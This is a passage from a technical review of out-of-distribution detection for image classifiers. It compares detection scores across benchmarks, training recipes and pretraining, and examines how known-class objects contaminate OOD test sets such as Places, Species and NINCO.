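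Kirchheim and colleagues may overstate how hard it is to separate post-hoc scores, because their significance test treats the results of two methods as independent. If researchers compute both scores on the same networks and splits, a hard split lowers both results, and its effect partly cancels out in the difference. If 1,000 tests still can't separate two methods, the difference is probably too small to matter in practice.

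Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, found that the ranking also depends on the amount of training data. They compared MSP, ODIN and single-layer Mahalanobis distance on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, using the same type of network and no OOD data for tuning. These are the numbers of pairs on which one score beat another:

| Comparison | All training data | 10% of training data |
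|---|---|---|
| ODIN beats MSP | 14 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis beats MSP | 14 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis beats ODIN | 12 of 16 | 3 of 16 |

Tajwar and colleagues attribute the Mahalanobis score's decline to its covariance matrix being harder to estimate with less data. Winning 14 of 16 pairs is fairly consistent, so the reversal between the columns supports the claim in the paper's title better than the variation within the first column does.

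Mahalanobis distance does much better in this study than in OpenOOD. The two share only some ID datasets, as this study includes SVHN but not ImageNet. This study also alters each image to raise its Mahalanobis score before computing the final score. Win counts ignore margins, so a narrow win offsets a 20-point loss.

Tajwar and colleagues also made two artificial datasets to show why no score can be best on every dataset. In the first, the OOD points lie far from both the known classes and the boundary between them. A linear classifier becomes more confident farther from the boundary, so MSP has an AUROC of 0%, while distance to the nearest training point has an AUROC of 100%. In the second, the OOD points lie close to the boundary, near a few stray ID points, and MSP reaches 100% while the distance score reaches 32.5%.

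### Results from 2025 and 2026

OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) is a public leaderboard that accepts results from other researchers. *COOkeD* (2025) reproduces its top entries. Among the ordinary post-hoc scores, SCALE does especially well on ImageNet-1K, with 81.4% on near-OOD data and 96.5% on far-OOD data.

SCALE is a successor to ASH that removes no activations. It multiplies them by a factor that depends on

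r = (sum of all activations) / (sum of the largest activations)

and then computes the energy score. If the largest activations make up half of the total, r is 2, and if they make up four fifths, r is 1.25. Inputs dominated by a few large activations, which Sun, Guo and Li found to be typical of OOD images, therefore get a smaller boost.

Another entry, CombOOD, scores 95.2% on near-OOD data and 90.2% on far-OOD data. This would be a large advance, but CombOOD is the only ImageNet-1K entry in *COOkeD* that scores higher on near-OOD than on far-OOD data. *COOkeD* also leaves it out of its own further tests because of "implementation issues". Until another team reproduces the result, SCALE is a safer reference point.

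Regmi (2025), in *AdaSCALE*, changes the set of "largest activations" for each input, depending on how much they shift when a few pixels change slightly. With a ResNet-50, he reports gains over SCALE of 6.4% in near-OOD AUROC and 0.8% in far-OOD AUROC, but the method needs more computation. His test groups also include ImageNet-O and Places, so his results aren't directly comparable with those on the leaderboard. He says the method works well across eight architectures, but in the Swin Transformer tests in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, it averaged 82.6%, almost the same as MSP.

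Newer papers often use OpenOOD's networks and test sets. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), for example, runs every detector in its comparison on OpenOOD's classifiers. Some papers copy earlier results instead of repeating the tests. *COOkeD* takes them from the leaderboard, and Park and colleagues take them from the v1.5 paper. Reusing this material saves work and keeps the tests the same, but researchers are again running their own methods, on test sets that have been known for years.

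Park and colleagues' method, FOLD, measures how sharply the energy function curves as the features change, which tends to be more for OOD inputs. Averaged over all the test sets in each benchmark, the best AUROCs in their comparison are:

| Benchmark | Best method | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FOLD | 92.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | FOLD with ReAct | 82.2% |
| ImageNet-200 | FOLD with ASH | 89.7% |
| ImageNet-1K | ASH | 88.7% |

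The comparison leaves out SCALE. Averaged in the same way, SCALE's leaderboard results are 90.3% on ImageNet-200 and 90.5% on ImageNet-1K, higher than any result in the table for those benchmarks. On CIFAR-100 the average is 81.3%, slightly below FOLD with ReAct, so there is still no single winner.

FOLD's results also depend on how its exponent α is chosen. The method divides each feature vector by its length raised to the power α, and the best α differs between datasets. Park and colleagues set α by hand for the results above, but they also offer an automatic rule that needs no OOD data. The rule deletes the logit of the correct class from ID examples, treats the results as artificial outliers, and picks the α that best separates them from the originals. On ImageNet-1K, using this rule instead of setting α by hand lowers the AUROC of FOLD with ReAct from 88.0% to 83.9%.

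ReAct alone is much less sensitive to tuning. OpenOOD reports an average of 87.2% on the same benchmark after tuning it on OpenImage-O images. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) reports averages from 86.1% to 86.7%, depending on how many classes it held out for tuning. FOLD with ReAct therefore beats plain ReAct with α set by hand, but loses to it when neither method is tuned on OOD data.

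## Experiments that vary the classifier

The comparisons so far mostly change the score and keep the network fixed. Other studies keep the score fixed and vary the network. The first of these surveyed existing classifiers, and later ones compared networks that differ only in their training. A new training recipe can improve a score's detection performance or severely reduce it.

### Surveys of existing classifiers

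Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, tested 525 public ImageNet classifiers. They took OOD images from classes of the full ImageNet that are not among the standard 1,000. For each classifier, they sorted these classes by its average confidence on their images and formed 11 difficulty levels from the sorted list. Setting the levels separately for each classifier avoids the flaw of ImageNet-O, whose images specifically fool a ResNet-50, but two classifiers may be tested on different classes at the same level.

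More accurate classifiers tended to detect OOD images better. Networks trained to imitate another network's outputs, a technique called knowledge distillation, also tended to detect them better. Some vision transformers did better than every other kind of model.

Vaze and colleagues (2022) had found the same link in *Open-Set Recognition: A Good Closed-Set Classifier is All You Need?* Across several architectures and training losses, accuracy on the known classes correlated strongly with AUROC for detecting unknown ones. When they improved a plain classifier through longer training, stronger augmentation and similar changes, and used the maximum logit as the score, it did about as well as specialised open-set methods.

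A correlation across public models cannot show that accuracy causes better detection. Large networks may be both more accurate and better at detection because they learn richer features. In that case, raising one network's accuracy might not improve its detection. Vaze and colleagues' training experiment is stronger evidence than this correlation, but a new training recipe can affect detection in ways other than by raising accuracy.

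*One Model, Many Behaviors* makes the first of these objections and adds that both teams relied mainly on MSP or a few simple scores. It also points out that a later paper, *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024), reported a negative correlation in large-scale tests.

### One architecture, 56 ways of training it

To remove these confounders, *One Model, Many Behaviors* compares 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet alone. One uses the original training recipe, and fifteen use adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered to mislead it. Most of the others use data augmentation, contrastive pretraining or modern recipes that combine many improvements. The researchers ran 21 scores on each network and retuned the adjustable ones each time, so a bad result doesn't come from settings chosen for another network.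 They added handwritten digits, pictures of clothes and the synthetic images from NINCO to OpenOOD's near-OOD and far-OOD sets.

These are the accuracies of seven of the networks, with AUROCs averaged over all scores and test sets:

| Training | Accuracy | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, strong alterations | 56.2% | 74.5% |
| Adversarial, alterations of size zero | 75.9% | 88.9% |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 89.7% |
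| MixUp | 77.6% | 84.1% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 79.7% |
| timm A2, a modern recipe | 79.9% | 86.7% |
| TorchVision 2, a modern recipe | 80.9% | 74.3% |

The second row is effectively ordinary training. AugMix and MixUp give the same accuracy, but their AUROC differs by more than five points. The most accurate network detects out-of-distribution inputs about as badly as one that mislabels 44% of its images.

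Detection rises with accuracy up to the original network's 76.2%, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that, it falls slightly, with a correlation of −0.08. Most of the low-accuracy networks are adversarially trained, so the rise may be due more to that technique than to accuracy. The paper calls even an overall correlation of 0.04 highly significant, but so small a correlation can reach significance only because the calculation includes thousands of combinations of network, score and test set. These combinations come from just 56 networks and are far from independent. The study's firmer result is that accuracy predicts detection poorly among networks with the same architecture.

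Some training recipes especially hurt OOD detection because they change the logits and features that detection scores depend on. MixUp blends two training images and their labels, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels to match. The TorchVision 2 recipe uses both, along with label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to all the others. In ordinary training, a larger gap between the correct logit and the rest always lowers the loss. If label smoothing spreads 10% of the probability over 1,000 classes, the loss is lowest when the gap is log(0.9001/0.0001), or about 9.1, and rises if the gap grows further.

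The researchers found that all three recipes shrink the features and make them vary less. With TorchVision 2, the share of activations close to zero also rises more than a hundredfold. On the iNaturalist plants, FPR95 changed as follows:

| Training | Maximum logit | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| MixUp | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision 2 | 77.5% | 88.6% |

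The activation pattern that ReAct relies on weakens under the newer training recipes, and ReAct goes from clearly better than the maximum logit to clearly worse.

Each training recipe changes several things at once, so comparing recipes doesn't show which change makes detection worse. MixUp and CutMix alone account for much of the decline.

### Why accuracy and detection often rise together

Simple arithmetic explains part of the link. AUROC is a share of correctly ranked pairs, so we can split it by whether the classifier labels the ID image correctly. If a is the classifier's accuracy on the ID test images, then

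AUROC = a × (AUROC with correctly classified ID images) + (1 − a) × (AUROC with misclassified ID images)

*One Model, Many Behaviors* reports both parts across its 56 networks. The last column gives the AUROC for distinguishing correctly classified ID images from misclassified ones, without using any OOD images.

| Score | Correct against OOD | Misclassified against OOD | Correct against misclassified |
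|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.7% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 89.1% | 84.0% | 63.2% |
| GRAM | 89.7% | 89.7% | 50.0% |

GRAM, a score from 2020, measures how strongly the features in many layers occur together and compares these values with the ranges seen in training. Unlike GRAM, which contains no information about whether the predicted label is right, MSP contains a great deal, so it confuses misclassified ID images with OOD images.

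If accuracy rises from 60% to 76% while the first two columns stay the same, the AUROC of MSP rises from 81.5% to 85.2%, even though the network is no better at separating either group from OOD images. GRAM's AUROC does not rise. A survey that relies on MSP will therefore find a link between accuracy and detection even if more accurate networks have not learned more about unfamiliar images.

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund had proposed this explanation in *A noisy elephant in the room* (2024), after deliberately lowering classifiers' accuracy. They did this by training on data with some wrong labels, which are common in practice because annotators make mistakes. For CIFAR-10 they used three sets of labels from crowd workers, with 9%, 17% and 40% errors. They also used noisy labels for CIFAR-100 and Clothing1M, a collection of photographs from shopping websites, and made artificial versions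 of the noisy label sets with the same error rates. Training on each label set with three architectures, three random seeds and two stopping points gave 396 classifiers, on which they tested 20 detection scores. The test labels were always clean.

With 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, the median AUROC across all networks and scores fell by more than five points. MSP had a median AUROC of about 50% at separating misclassified ID images from OOD images, and this varied little with the classifier's accuracy. Only four scores, all of which use the features, had a median of at least 60%.

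The next table gives each score's best AUROC among the 18 networks trained with each set of labels. The noisy labels are real human or web labels.

| Score | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 9% wrong | CIFAR-10, 40% wrong | Clothing1M, clean | Clothing1M, 38% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 94.5% | 89.5% | 88.6% | 91.0% | 89.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 96.1% | 87.9% | 86.7% | 87.1% | 91.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 93.6% | 90.1% | 86.3% | 85.3% | 85.5% |
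| Energy | 91.3% | 84.9% | 83.0% | 85.2% | 76.3% |
| MSP | 91.3% | 85.2% | 82.5% | 77.6% | 66.0% |

Mahalanobis distance performs far better here than in OpenOOD, where it did worse than MSP on every benchmark. Taking the best of 18 networks favours scores that vary a lot between networks. Most of the seven OOD sets, which include satellite images, food and house numbers, are also far from the training classes. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues ran a harder test with pretrained networks and held-out bird species and aircraft models. All 20 scores in that test were poor at separating misclassified images of known classes from images of unknown classes, and label noise moved AUROC closer to 50%.

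Accuracy doesn't fully explain detection performance in this experiment either. Artificial errors spread evenly over all images reduced accuracy about as much as real errors at the same rate, but usually hurt detection more. The researchers suggest that real errors cluster on certain classes and kinds of image, so a network can learn to assign low confidence to those and high confidence to the rest. They also ask whether a detector should accept misclassified images at all. An operator who wants to catch every wrong label may prefer MSP because it tends to reject these images.

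### Training objectives and the number of classes

Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, which rewards a high probability for the correct class. Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, compared it with three alternatives on a ResNet-18, with five training runs each. Prototype loss pulls each image towards a central point for its class. Average-precision loss rewards ranking the members of a class above all other images. Triplet loss takes an image, another of the same class and one of a different class, and penalises the network unless

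(distance to the same class) + margin < (distance to the other class)

The cells give accuracy, near-OOD AUROC and far-OOD AUROC on OpenOOD's test sets:

| Objective | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.0 / 88.2 / 91.0% | 77.1 / 80.9 / 80.5% | 86.7 / 83.5 / 91.2% |
| Prototype | 95.1 / 87.9 / 91.3% | 78.2 / 80.0 / 79.9% | 86.1 / 80.8 / 89.7% |
| Average precision | 94.9 / 88.8 / 92.3% | 77.2 / 79.3 / 77.7% | 86.7 / 82.5 / 90.5% |
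| Triplet | 93.6 / 88.9 / 92.3% | 69.0 / 77.0 / 80.5% | 68.1 / 74.4 / 84.7% |

On CIFAR-100, the triplet network is eight points less accurate than the cross-entropy network but detects far-OOD data equally well. The prototype-loss network is the most accurate on CIFAR-100 but not the best at detection. Cross-entropy is the safest choice overall, though its lead is small and another loss does better on CIFAR-10.

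Genç and colleagues changed the score along with the objective. They used the distance to the nearest training image for the triplet network and MSP or entropy for the others, and they state that their results describe these pairs of objective and score. OpenOOD's results help separate the two factors. Nearest-neighbour distance on an ordinary cross-entropy ResNet-18 reached 81.6% and 93.2% on ImageNet-200, far above the triplet network, so the triplet network's weaker results there are probably due to its objective rather than the distance score.

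Claros Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, varied the number of classes and the kind of network. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 with either its 20 broad or 100 narrow labels, and Tiny ImageNet with 200 classes. In each case, they trained a convolutional network (VGG-13) from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer. They left misclassified in-distribution images out of the OOD tests, so the tests did not penalize maximum softmax probability (MSP) for rejecting images that the classifier got wrong.

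On VGG-13, energy and the maximum logit were among the best scores for near-OOD data. With more distant data and more classes, the best scores were based on the geometry of the features, such as fDBD, which estimates the distance to the nearest boundary between classes. On the transformer, two other scores were consistently among the best. One was GradNorm, which measures the size of a gradient in the last layer. The other measures how poorly a compressed representation fitted to the training features reconstructs the features of a new input. The two networks differ in architecture, size and pretraining, so the change in ranking can't be attributed to any one of these.

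They also conclude that Monte Carlo dropout helps more as the number of classes grows. Their measure, AUGRC, averages over all thresholds the share of inputs that the system accepts wrongly. Counting the tests in which the best dropout method beat the best method without dropout gives:

| Training set | Classes | Wins for dropout |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1 of 9 |
| CIFAR-100, broad labels | 20 | 5 of 9 |
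| CIFAR-100, narrow labels | 100 | 5 of 9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 9 of 9 |

The images change along with the number of classes, so either could produce the pattern. The two middle rows use the same images, and their count is the same with 20 labels as with 100. Something other than the number of classes may therefore explain the Tiny ImageNet result.

### Feature lengths and Mahalanobis++

Networks also differ in the lengths of their feature vectors. Leaving out the constant, each logit is

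f_j(x) = ‖w_j‖ × ‖h(x)‖ × cos(angle between w_j and h(x))

where w_j holds the last layer's weights for class j. Longer features push the largest logit up. Wang and colleagues found that ID images have longer features than OOD images in the networks they examined, and they suggest that this is why the maximum logit and the energy score did best in their tests.

MSP also responds to feature length, but it saturates. Doubling the features of an input with logits (4, 1, 0) gives logits of (8, 2, 0). Energy rises from 4.07 to 8.00, while MSP rises only from 0.94 to 0.997. If a training recipe compresses the feature lengths, as MixUp and CutMix do, energy loses much of this advantage.

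Mahalanobis distance is among the best scores on some ImageNet networks and among the worst on others. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) traced this inconsistency to large variations in feature length, which violate the score's assumption that every class is Gaussian with the same covariance. They scale every feature vector to length one before computing the class means and the covariance matrix Σ, and leave the rest of the score unchanged.

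An invented example with two features shows how the length of a feature vector can mislead. The class mean is (4, 0) and Σ is the identity matrix, so the distance is the squared Euclidean distance. An ID image with features (8, 0) points in the same direction as the mean but has a distance of 16. An OOD image with features (2, 2) points 45 degrees away but has a distance of 8, so it wrongly appears closer to the class. Scaling all three vectors to length 1 moves the mean to (1, 0) and changes the distances to 0 for the ID image and 0.59 for the OOD image.

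Müller and Hein report that scaling the features improved the score consistently across 44 models with different architectures and pretraining, which is more persuasive than a large gain on one network. The scaled features still can't be Gaussian, since they all lie on a sphere, but a shared covariance matrix describes them better than it describes the unscaled features. The nearest-neighbour score of Sun and colleagues already included this scaling, which may be one reason it still works well on unfamiliar networks.

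### Pretraining and image-text models

In one case, pretraining improved detection more than any new detection score did. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) fine-tuned a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 after pretraining it on the full ImageNet. It detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of over 96%, compared with 85% for the best earlier method. However, the full ImageNet has many pictures of airplanes, birds and trucks, so the network had already been trained on images of CIFAR-10 classes, though these were not among the classifier's labels. Bitterwolf and colleagues' results on NINCO, in the next section, also bear on pretraining. Li and colleagues argue that larger models and more data do not solve the basic problem.

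If pretraining matters this much, fine-tuning may be unnecessary. Cappio Borlino, Lu and Tommasi (2024), in *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, tested this by comparing new images with labelled ID images directly in a pretrained network's feature space. They split the classes of one data set into known and unknown halves, so that differences in camera or framing would not reveal which images were unknown. In one test, the network had to distinguish 98 known car models from 98 unknown ones. In a second group of tests, the labelled images and the test images also differed in style. The best pretrained models gave a large improvement without fine-tuning, though fine-tuning was still better in some situations. Uppaal and colleagues also found mixed results for text, where the network without fine-tuning failed on new topics from a familiar source.

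Image-text models don't need labelled images. OpenAI released CLIP in 2021 after training it on 400 million captioned pictures to give matching images and texts similar vectors. To build a classifier, a user writes a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for each class and compares each phrase's vector with the image's. The label list alone determines what is OOD, because any given object may have appeared in CLIP's training data. In Galil and colleagues' survey, the best CLIP model detected unknown classes better than 96% of the other models did.

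Ming and colleagues (2022) proposed maximum concept matching (MCM) in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*. Let sⱼ(x) be the cosine similarity between the image and the text for class j. The score is

S(x) = max exp(sⱼ(x)/τ) / (exp(s₁(x)/τ) + … + exp(sₙ(x)/τ))

This is MSP applied to similarities, with a temperature τ that Ming and colleagues set to 1. The similarities differ by only a few tenths at most, so at this temperature the score is close to

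S(x) ≈ (1 + (highest similarity) − (average similarity)) / n

It therefore ranks images by how far the best-matching label stands out from the rest.

MCM knows nothing about what an OOD image might show. NegLabel, from Jiang and colleagues (2024) in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, adds thousands of "negative" labels, which are words from a large dictionary database that are unlike the known class names. The score is the share of the total that goes to known labels:

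S(x) = K(x) / (K(x) + N(x))

K(x) is the sum of exp(s/τ) over the known labels, and N(x) is the same sum over the negative labels. τ is 0.01, which magnifies small differences in s.

Suppose the known labels are dog, cat and horse, and "kettle" is the only negative label. These similarities are invented:

| Image | Dog | Cat | Horse | Kettle | MCM | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.352 | 0.99999 |
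| Kettle | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.337 | 0.00007 |

Both scores rank the dog higher, but NegLabel does so by a much larger margin because one of its labels fits the kettle. With the same version of CLIP, MCM had an average FPR95 of 42.7% on Huang and Li's four ImageNet test sets, and NegLabel had 25.4%.

Those sets show plants, scenes and textures, and a dictionary has many words for these that are unlike the ImageNet classes. Near-OOD data should be harder for NegLabel, because its selection rule discards words that resemble a known class, including those that would name a near-OOD object. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) introduced ImageNet-X, in which the known and unknown classes are close in meaning. Recent CLIP-based methods performed poorly on it and on two companion benchmarks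 that add style changes and field data, and no method was consistently best. The next section reports how well negative labels work on the hand-checked images of Fi-ImageNet-1k.

### Rankings that survive a change of classifier

*One Model, Many Behaviors* offers the best estimate of how far a ranking of scores carries over to other networks. Its analysis of variance divides the variation in AUROC among possible sources:

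| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Kind of OOD data | 34.2% |
| Pairing of network and score | 21.1% |
| Network alone | 9.7% |
| Score alone | 7.1% |
| Other combinations and remainder | 28.0% |

A score's general quality accounts for 7% of the variation, while its fit with a particular network accounts for three times as much. Leaving out near-OOD data raises the second share to about a third. Nearly all scores perform poorly on near-OOD data, which hides the differences between them.

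Across the 56 networks, SCALE had the best mean rank (5.2 out of 21), followed by GRAM (6.5), and MSP was among the lower-ranked scores. SCALE's results were excellent on some networks and mediocre on others, while GRAM's varied much less. Like ASH and ReAct, SCALE was at or near its best on the original ResNet-50, the network on which researchers usually develop such scores. The ranking depends on which networks are in the sample, and a quarter of these were adversarially trained networks, which few operators would use.

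Some of the steadier scores work poorly when the architecture changes. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that GRAM and the multi-layer Mahalanobis score worked best on a ResNet-18 but often fell below 50% on the other two architectures, a small transformer and a network without convolutions or attention. However, GRAM, nearest neighbours and relative Mahalanobis distance still worked well on the four vision transformers that *One Model, Many Behaviors* adds as a check, while scores that reshape activations got much worse.

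Nearest-neighbour distance has the broadest support as a score to try on an unfamiliar network. Its performance was fairly stable across training recipes, label noise and those four transformers, but it did worse than MSP on near-OOD data in three of OpenOOD's four benchmarks. ReAct, ASH and SCALE are reasonable choices for a conventionally trained ResNet-50, but an operator whose network was trained with MixUp, CutMix or label smoothing should test them on that network first.

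## Audits of the test images

The comparisons so far assume that the images in an OOD test set show no known class. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked this by hand for ImageNet classifiers. They searched 400 random images from each of the common test sets for objects from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They counted an image as OOD only if it showed no such object, even in the background, and left out images they could not decide on.

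In several sets, more than half of the images contained a known class. To measure the effect, Rozumnyi and colleagues tested EVA02-L, a vision transformer with about 300 million parameters, on each full set and then on only the sampled images that passed the check. Each FPR95 below is the best of 21 scores.

| OOD set | Images with a known class | FPR95, full set | FPR95, checked images |
|---|---|---|---|
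| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| Species | 57.0% | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 18.0% | 12.3% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

The checked samples have only 151 to 383 images, so their FPR95s can be off by a few points. The drops on Species and SSB-easy are much larger than that.

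### Category overlap and stray objects

Some of these images are in the test sets because an "unknown" class coincides with a known one. Places includes hayfields, and ImageNet has a class for hay. The largest group in Species is fungi, most of which fit ImageNet's "mushroom" class. Comparing class names doesn't reliably catch such cases. For example, the full ImageNet has a "police dog" class, which WordNet (the dictionary database behind ImageNet's classes) doesn't link to any breed, but most of the pictures in it show German shepherds, which are a known class.

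Other known objects appear in the test images by accident. A photograph of a table knife may include a plate, and many of the "striped" images in Textures show a zebra. Photographs of places contain many objects, while a close-up of a plant usually shows little else. This helps explain why known objects are so much more common in Places than in the iNaturalist plants, although Huang and Li chose the classes for both by hand.

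The rule that any visible object counts is strict. If a photograph shows a flying fox with oranges behind it, an operator might still want the system to reject it, because the bat is the main subject. The count also depends on how hard the auditor looks. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and at first tried to mark every known object. They gave this up because some objects were only a few dozen pixels wide, and whether an annotator noticed them depended on effort.

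### What contamination does to the results

Let p be the share of an OOD set that contains known objects. Then

measured FPR95 = p × (share of those images accepted) + (1 − p) × (share of the other images accepted)

If test images with known objects score like ordinary ID images, a perfect detector at the usual threshold accepts 95% of them and none of the others. Its measured FPR95 on Places is then 0.595 × 95%, or about 57%. Its AUROC is at most 1 − p/2, where p is the share of test images with known objects. This limit is 70% for Places and 79% for SSB-hard. SSB-hard is one of the two near-OOD sets for ImageNet in OpenOOD, so even a perfect detector would average only about 90% on that group. Test images with known objects may therefore account for some of the apparently slow progress on near-OOD data.

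EVA02-L's FPR95 of 25.3% on Places is far below this supposed floor, which is possible only if the detector rejects many images that contain known objects. Its FPR95 on the checked images was 9.2%, so the formula implies that it accepted only about 36% of the images with known objects. This estimate is rough because a different score was best on each version of the set. A low FPR95 on a contaminated set is therefore partly due to the detector rejecting images that contain objects the classifier was trained to recognise.

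Better classifiers can score worse for the same reason. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a photograph of an empty desert road with a pole beside it, and "pole" is an ImageNet class. A strong vision transformer recognises the pole and gives it a high probability, so the test records a false acceptance. A weaker ResNet-50 recognises nothing and gives every class a low probability, which the test counts as a correct rejection.

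Contamination also hides differences between scores. Removing the images with known objects from the 400 Species images lowered the transformer's FPR95 by 25.6 points for MSP and 33.2 points for Mahalanobis distance.

The small-image sets have the same fault. In *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) found that about 15% of the Tiny ImageNet test images show CIFAR-10 classes, including six breeds of dog. ODIN nevertheless had an FPR95 of 0.46% on the full set, so it accepted at most about 3% of those overlapping images, compared with 95% of the CIFAR-10 images. It was evidently distinguishing the two collections rather than the classes, perhaps with help from resizing artefacts.

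Moving these images to the ID side raised ODIN's FPR95 to 55.0% and the energy score's from 1.6% to 50.6%. The threshold then has to accept 95% of a mixture that includes roughly 1,500 Tiny ImageNet pictures, which means accepting at least 60% of those pictures. A score that depends on the source of an image can meet that requirement only by also accepting many other Tiny ImageNet pictures.

### NINCO

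Because class names are not enough, Bitterwolf and colleagues built a new test set, NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), by inspecting every image themselves. It has 5,879 images in 64 classes, 35 of which come from Species and the rest from sources such as Places, Flickr and a collection of food photographs. For each image, the researchers could see the five ImageNet classes that a vision transformer ranked most likely. They removed the image if an object from any ImageNet class was even partly visible or if they were unsure. They also removed images that did not show the intended object, such as pictures of an animal's tracks.

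The ImageNet classes were interpreted broadly. One class has both the general name "orangutan" and the Latin name of the Bornean species. Because the general name also covers Sumatran orangutans, they could not be used as OOD examples. Northern elephant seals were acceptable because they are not sea lions, which have visible ears.

These are mean FPR95s over the 64 classes for some of the networks they tested:

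| Network | Extra pretraining | Accuracy | MSP | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | Full ImageNet | 86.0% | 51.9% | 37.8% | 27.5% | 31.2% |
| Vision transformer | None | 81.1% | 69.5% | 67.7% | 60.0% | 57.1% |
| Vision transformer | CLIP | 86.6% | 61.9% | 61.6% | 52.7% | 50.5% |
| ConvNeXt (convolutional) | Full ImageNet | 86.3% | 47.2% | 41.1% | 49.6% | 42.4% |
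| ConvNeXt (convolutional) | None | 84.4% | 64.7% | 71.5% | 65.8% | 60.6% |
| ResNet-50 | None | 80.4% | 72.4% | 74.3% | 85.9% | 69.5% |

Pretraining on the full ImageNet helps because it raises accuracy, which tends to improve MSP, and produces features in which distances are more informative. It lowered the vision transformer's FPR95 by more than 32 points with Mahalanobis distance and by 18 points with MSP.

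Pretraining on more data does not always improve detection. The transformer that started from CLIP was slightly more accurate than the one pretrained on the full ImageNet, but its best FPR95 in the table was 23 points worse. Training an EfficientNet with a further 300 million images improved its accuracy but raised its FPR95 with relative Mahalanobis distance from 54.6% to 68.7%. The best FPR95 for CLIP without fine-tuning was 67.1%.

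The full ImageNet contains some of NINCO's classes, including fur seals, so a network pretrained on it might have an unfair advantage. The NINCO paper compared these classes with the rest and found no substantial difference in how much pretraining helped. The gain therefore seems to come from generally better features, not from having seen the test classes.

The detection methods ranked differently on the 17 synthetic tests. Mahalanobis distance, its relative version and ViM each failed several of these tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. On a ConvNeXt without pretraining, Mahalanobis distance accepted every plain black, white and grey image as in-distribution. A simpler score, the cosine similarity between an image's features and the nearest class mean, failed several tests on only seven networks.

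### ImageNet-OOD and changes of appearance

NINCO's photographs come from different collections than ImageNet's, so a detector might still use differences in framing or processing. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tried to remove these differences in *ImageNet-OOD* by taking OOD images from the full ImageNet, whose creators gathered all the pictures the same way. Their set has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

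They first discarded the known classes and every class above or below one of them in WordNet, such as "frozen dessert", which includes the known class "ice cream". They also discarded all living things, because WordNet's links between them are unreliable. For example, "herbivore" contains pictures of cattle but has no link to the cattle class. Next, they removed classes that a broad reading of the known ones might cover. A classifier of dogs and vehicles may in effect have learned "animal" and "vehicle", in which case it is unclear whether a cat is OOD.

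Finally, they spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart from the known ones, which ruled out violas because they look like violins. They then spent six hours reviewing the images, or less than a second per image for one reviewer, so this check must have been much quicker than NINCO's.

They tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The last column below shows whether a score ranks ImageNet-R, which has drawings and sculptures of known classes, above ImageNet-OOD. All figures are AUROCs.

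| Score | ImageNet against OpenImage-O | ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 38.9% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% |
| ASH | 90.1% | 79.5% | 46.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0% | 59.3% | 36.9% |

ASH beats MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O, but no score beats MSP by more than a point on ImageNet-OOD. All the scores in the table rank a drawing of a known class below a photograph of an unknown class more than half the time, and the newer scores do so more often than MSP.

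ImageNet-OOD may have harder classes, so this alone doesn't show that the newer scores react to appearance. The researchers therefore sorted ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD images by their distance to the nearest ImageNet image, as measured by a network trained on a different photo collection. At equal distances, energy, ViM and ReAct detected the altered images of known classes better than the photographs of new classes. The argument assumes that the network's distances fairly measure similarity for both drawings and photographs, which is hard to verify.

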